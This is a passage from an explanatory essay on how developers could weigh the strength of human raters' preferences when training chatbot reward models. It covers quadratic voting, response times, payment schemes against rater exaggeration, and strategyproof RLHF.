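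Other prices do not have this property. If *v* votes cost *v* cubed, someone who cared four times as much would buy only twice as many votes. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* states that the quadratic price is the only one that works. It also shows that rational voters do not all have the same chance of changing the result, so the simple derivation rests on a false assumption. The mechanism still becomes efficient as the number of voters grows.

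"Efficient" here means that the side willing to pay more wins. If voters spend real money, Ben's $5 still beats Ana's $2. Organisers can also choose other currencies. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) lists tokens given to voters in equal numbers, tokens given in proportion to their shares in a company, and tokens they buy. Equal tokens remove the effect of income, but they introduce an assumption about how much people care.

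Suppose that a developer puts two questions to Ana and Ben, one about the length of answers and one about how the chatbot handles medical questions, and that they disagree on both. Ana depends on the chatbot and Ben hardly uses it. Each has 100 points, which are worth nothing afterwards, so both spend them all. A voter does best when the last point spent on each question brings the same gain, which again makes votes proportional to what is at stake:

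| | Ana's stake | Ana's votes | Ben's stake | Ben's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 40 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Length of answers | 30 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Points spent | | 64 + 36 = 100 | | 36 + 64 = 100 |

Ben wins on length by 8 votes to 6, although Ana has more than seven times as much at stake on that question. The votes correctly show that length matters more to Ben than medicine does, and that the reverse is true for Ana. But the equal budgets have multiplied his stakes by 2 and hers by 0.2. This has the same effect as rescaling both people's utilities to equal variance across all combinations of results on the two questions. Using equal budgets therefore amounts to assuming that everyone has the same total at stake, measured by the sum of their squared stakes. As with rescaling, one can defend this as a fair way to share influence even if it misdescribes how much people care.

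The points a rater spends on a pair also depend on the rest of the batch. A rater who gets ten trivial pairs will spend the same 100 points as a rater who gets ten life-and-death ones. Voters who know how the others will vote can also do better by spending dishonestly. If Ben is sure that he will lose on medicine, he should put all his points on length and cast ten votes there.

There is little evidence that budgets work better than ratings. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) notes that quadratic voting resembles score voting, in which people rate each candidate on a scale, and that nobody has yet compared it rigorously with more established systems. The survey on cumulative voting compared it with ranking, not ratings, and its respondents tended to prefer a simple method to a more accurate but complex one. For raters who judge hundreds of pairs, calculating squares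 may not be worth the effort.

### How long a choice takes

Response time gives some evidence of preference strength, because people often choose faster when they have a stronger preference. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence about the options until it reaches a threshold. This takes less time if one option is much better. Rating software can record the time without any extra effort from the rater.

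Raw times are poor measurements, because raters read at different speeds and some pairs are longer or harder than others. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore use only the order of the times within similar groups, such as the comparisons made by one rater. Their method, ResponseRank, sorts each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices wider gaps. It works like this:

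1. Suppose Ana chose between two poems in 2 seconds and between two summaries in 9 seconds. The list puts the poems first and the summaries second, with a fixed entry of 0 at the bottom.
2. The model's current reward gaps, measured in favour of the responses she chose, are 1.7 for the poems and 0.5 for the summaries.
3. The chance of any entry coming first is *e* to the power of its gap, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the entries still on the list. The poems come first with a chance of 67%, and the summaries then beat the fixed entry with a chance of 62%.
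4. The chance of the whole list is the product, 42%. If the two gaps were the other way round, it would be 17%.

Training raises the probability of the observed lists, so it favours gaps whose order matches the order of the times. The fixed entry at the bottom keeps the chosen responses ahead of the rejected ones. When a group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

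Kaufmann and colleagues first tested this on simulated raters who differed in speed. ResponseRank needed only 61% to 83% as much data to perform as well as the plain loss. Shuffling the response times removed much of this advantage, so the method was using them. ResponseRank also recovered the sizes of the gaps better, as measured by the correlation between the true and learned distances between items, ignoring direction. This is a more suitable test of strength than most benchmarks provide. But the simulated times depended on preference strength by design, so the simulation can't show that real raters' times do.

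When the researchers trained on real data from MultiPref, grouping comparisons by rater and by length, response time was not a useful signal. They suggest this is because MultiPref's raters also had to grade the strength, fill in categories and write justifications, which lengthened the recorded times. ResponseRank can use other signals, so they tried two more. Ranking each rater's "clear" preferences above their "slight" ones improved the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, by 0.6 points, a difference that chance could easily produce. Ranking pairs by how much the four raters agreed improved it by 3.0 points.

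The second result is discouraging for grades because it comes from a comparison on real data that doesn't require two raters to mean the same thing by a word. However, the researchers note that few groups contained both kinds of label and that raters' reports of strength are noisy. The gain from agreement also doesn't show that agreement measures strength. Four people will agree about a typo as readily as about a dangerous dose, and a reward model may improve because it learns most from the clearest labels.

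A simpler protocol might produce better times, but speed would still reflect skill and reading as well as preference. An experienced programmer may spot a bug in five seconds that takes a beginner ten minutes to find. The most serious errors are often the slowest to find. For example, a rater can see a misspelling at once but has to look up the correct dose of a drug. Time shares this weakness with choice consistency.

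Time doesn't provide a common unit either. Kaufmann and colleagues compare each person's response times only with that person's other times, because a slow reader would otherwise seem indifferent to everything. Ana's fastest choice and Ben's fastest choice therefore both rank first, whether Ben took two seconds or twenty. The method can at best show which of Ben's preferences are stronger than his others.

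### Raters who exaggerate

All these signals depend on people answering honestly. Under the squared-error loss, a rater who types $50 instead of $5 has ten times the effect on the average, and raters can inflate a hypothetical payment without spending anything. Chatbot users have more reason to inflate their answers than hired raters.

Raters are still tempted to exaggerate when labels leave out strength. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that under standard training on pooled choices, a rater always gains by acting as though their preferences were stronger than they are. Someone whose honest choices would favour A 73% of the time can pick A every time. The paper concludes that no report is optimal, since a more exaggerated one is always slightly better. But the gain shrinks quickly, because nobody can choose A more than 100% of the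 time.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests several defences, including voting rules that are harder to manipulate than the implicit Borda count, such as rules that choose the winner of head-to-head contests. These rules make exaggeration pointless by ignoring preference strength, so they don't help a utilitarian, who wants raters to report strength truthfully.

#### Charging for influence

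Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose charging raters for their influence. Each rater divides 100% between the answers according to how much they like each one, instead of choosing one. The paper's example shows how a rater can gain by exaggerating. One rater slightly favours the first answer and would honestly give it 60%, while all the others give it 20%. The rule takes the lowest percentage anybody gave each answer, 20% for the first and 40% for the second, and rescales them to add up to 100%, so the first answer gets 33%. If the lone rater gives it 87% instead, the lowest figure for the second answer drops to 13%, and the first gets the 60% that rater wanted.

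The rule in this example is unusually easy to exploit because one person can set the lowest figure, no matter how many others disagree. With ten raters and a plain average, the same lie would raise the first answer only from 24% to 27%, but a rater with an extreme view would still gain from overstating it.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, from auction theory, discourages exaggeration by charging each person for the loss that their report causes to everyone else. Suppose that short answers are worth $2 to Ana and long ones $1 to Ben, and that the developer picks whichever has the larger stated total. If both are honest, short answers win, and Ana pays $1 because Ben would have got long answers without her. If she claimed $200, the result and her payment would be the same. If Ben claimed $3, long answers would win, but he would have to pay $2, the amount Ana lost, for something worth $1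 to him.

Park and colleagues adapt this to percentages. The rule picks the percentages with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports, and each rater pays for the extra distance that their taking part puts between the result and the others' reports. They prove that each rater then does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do, and that the result maximises total welfare. They suggest that a government could collect the charges as a tax, or that a company could subtract them from raters' pay. Their experiments tested personalised reward models on summaries of Reddit posts but did not test the charges, so there is no evidence yet of how raters would respond to them.

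The theorem also assumes how much each rater loses relative to the others, which a utilitarian needs to find out. It uses the same formula for everyone, defining a rater's loss as the distance between their true percentages and the result. Two raters who both report 60% then lose the same amount from any result, even if one is a patient and the other is only curious. The charges are also in money, so a $1 charge deters Ben less than Ana if he is five times as rich as she is.

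Payments can also reward agreement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older methods, such as peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum, that pay people for truthful reports of their opinions when nobody can check the answers. These methods base each person's payment on how their answer relates to other people's answers. The formula needs care, because a plain bonus for matching other raters gives someone with an unusual preference a reason to hide it. Whitfill and Slocum paid about $15 an hour plus bonuses for agreement between raters, who agreed about 67% of the time on a small shared set. The bonus may have kept raters attentive, but it would have penalised anyone who cared strongly about something the others didn't.

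#### Strategic raters without payments

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, think payments are often impractical and look for a training method that makes honesty each rater's best strategy without them. They first show that raters can gain by lying about what they care about, as well as by overstating how much they care. Suppose Ana cares only about brevity and Ben only about friendliness. Response A scores 0.5 on both, while response B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on friendliness. A has the larger total, 1 against 0.75. If Ana pretends to dislike friendliness as much as she likes brevity, A's reported total falls to 0.5 and B wins, which raises her own utility from 0.5 to 0.75. In a more extreme example, one dishonest rater among many brings total welfare almost to zero by claiming to care about a quality that matters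 to nobody.

They then prove that any method that makes honesty best for everyone achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the possible welfare, where *k* is the number of raters. The proof relies on a classic theorem about voting, which says that a rule nobody can manipulate must either let one voter decide or choose between two options fixed in advance. For example, suppose that each of a hundred raters has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and that they all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. If one rater decided, they would pick their own favourite, for a total of 1, although the shared second choice would give 99.

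This result covers the worst case, and the researchers avoid it by assuming that the chatbot's qualities can be adjusted independently of one another. Their method uses each rater's choices to estimate how much that rater values each quality, then takes the median weight for each quality instead of the average. It also allows for uncertainty in the estimates. If three raters give friendliness weights of −1, 0.5 and 1, the median is 0.5, and it stays there even if the third rater raises the 1 to 100. Because the method estimates the weights from noisy choices, a rater can still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as each rater judges more pairs.

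Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that the result approaches the one with the greatest total welfare as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. This depends on the median being close to the average when there are many raters, which requires the same kind of symmetry as the sign estimator. The earlier group, in which four raters favour something by 0.5 and a fifth opposes it by 4, lacks that symmetry. Its median is 0.5 in favour and its average is 0.4 against, and a thousand raters in the same proportions would give the same figures. Using the median stops a lying fifth rater from overriding the other four, but it also overrules a fifth rater who is telling the truth.
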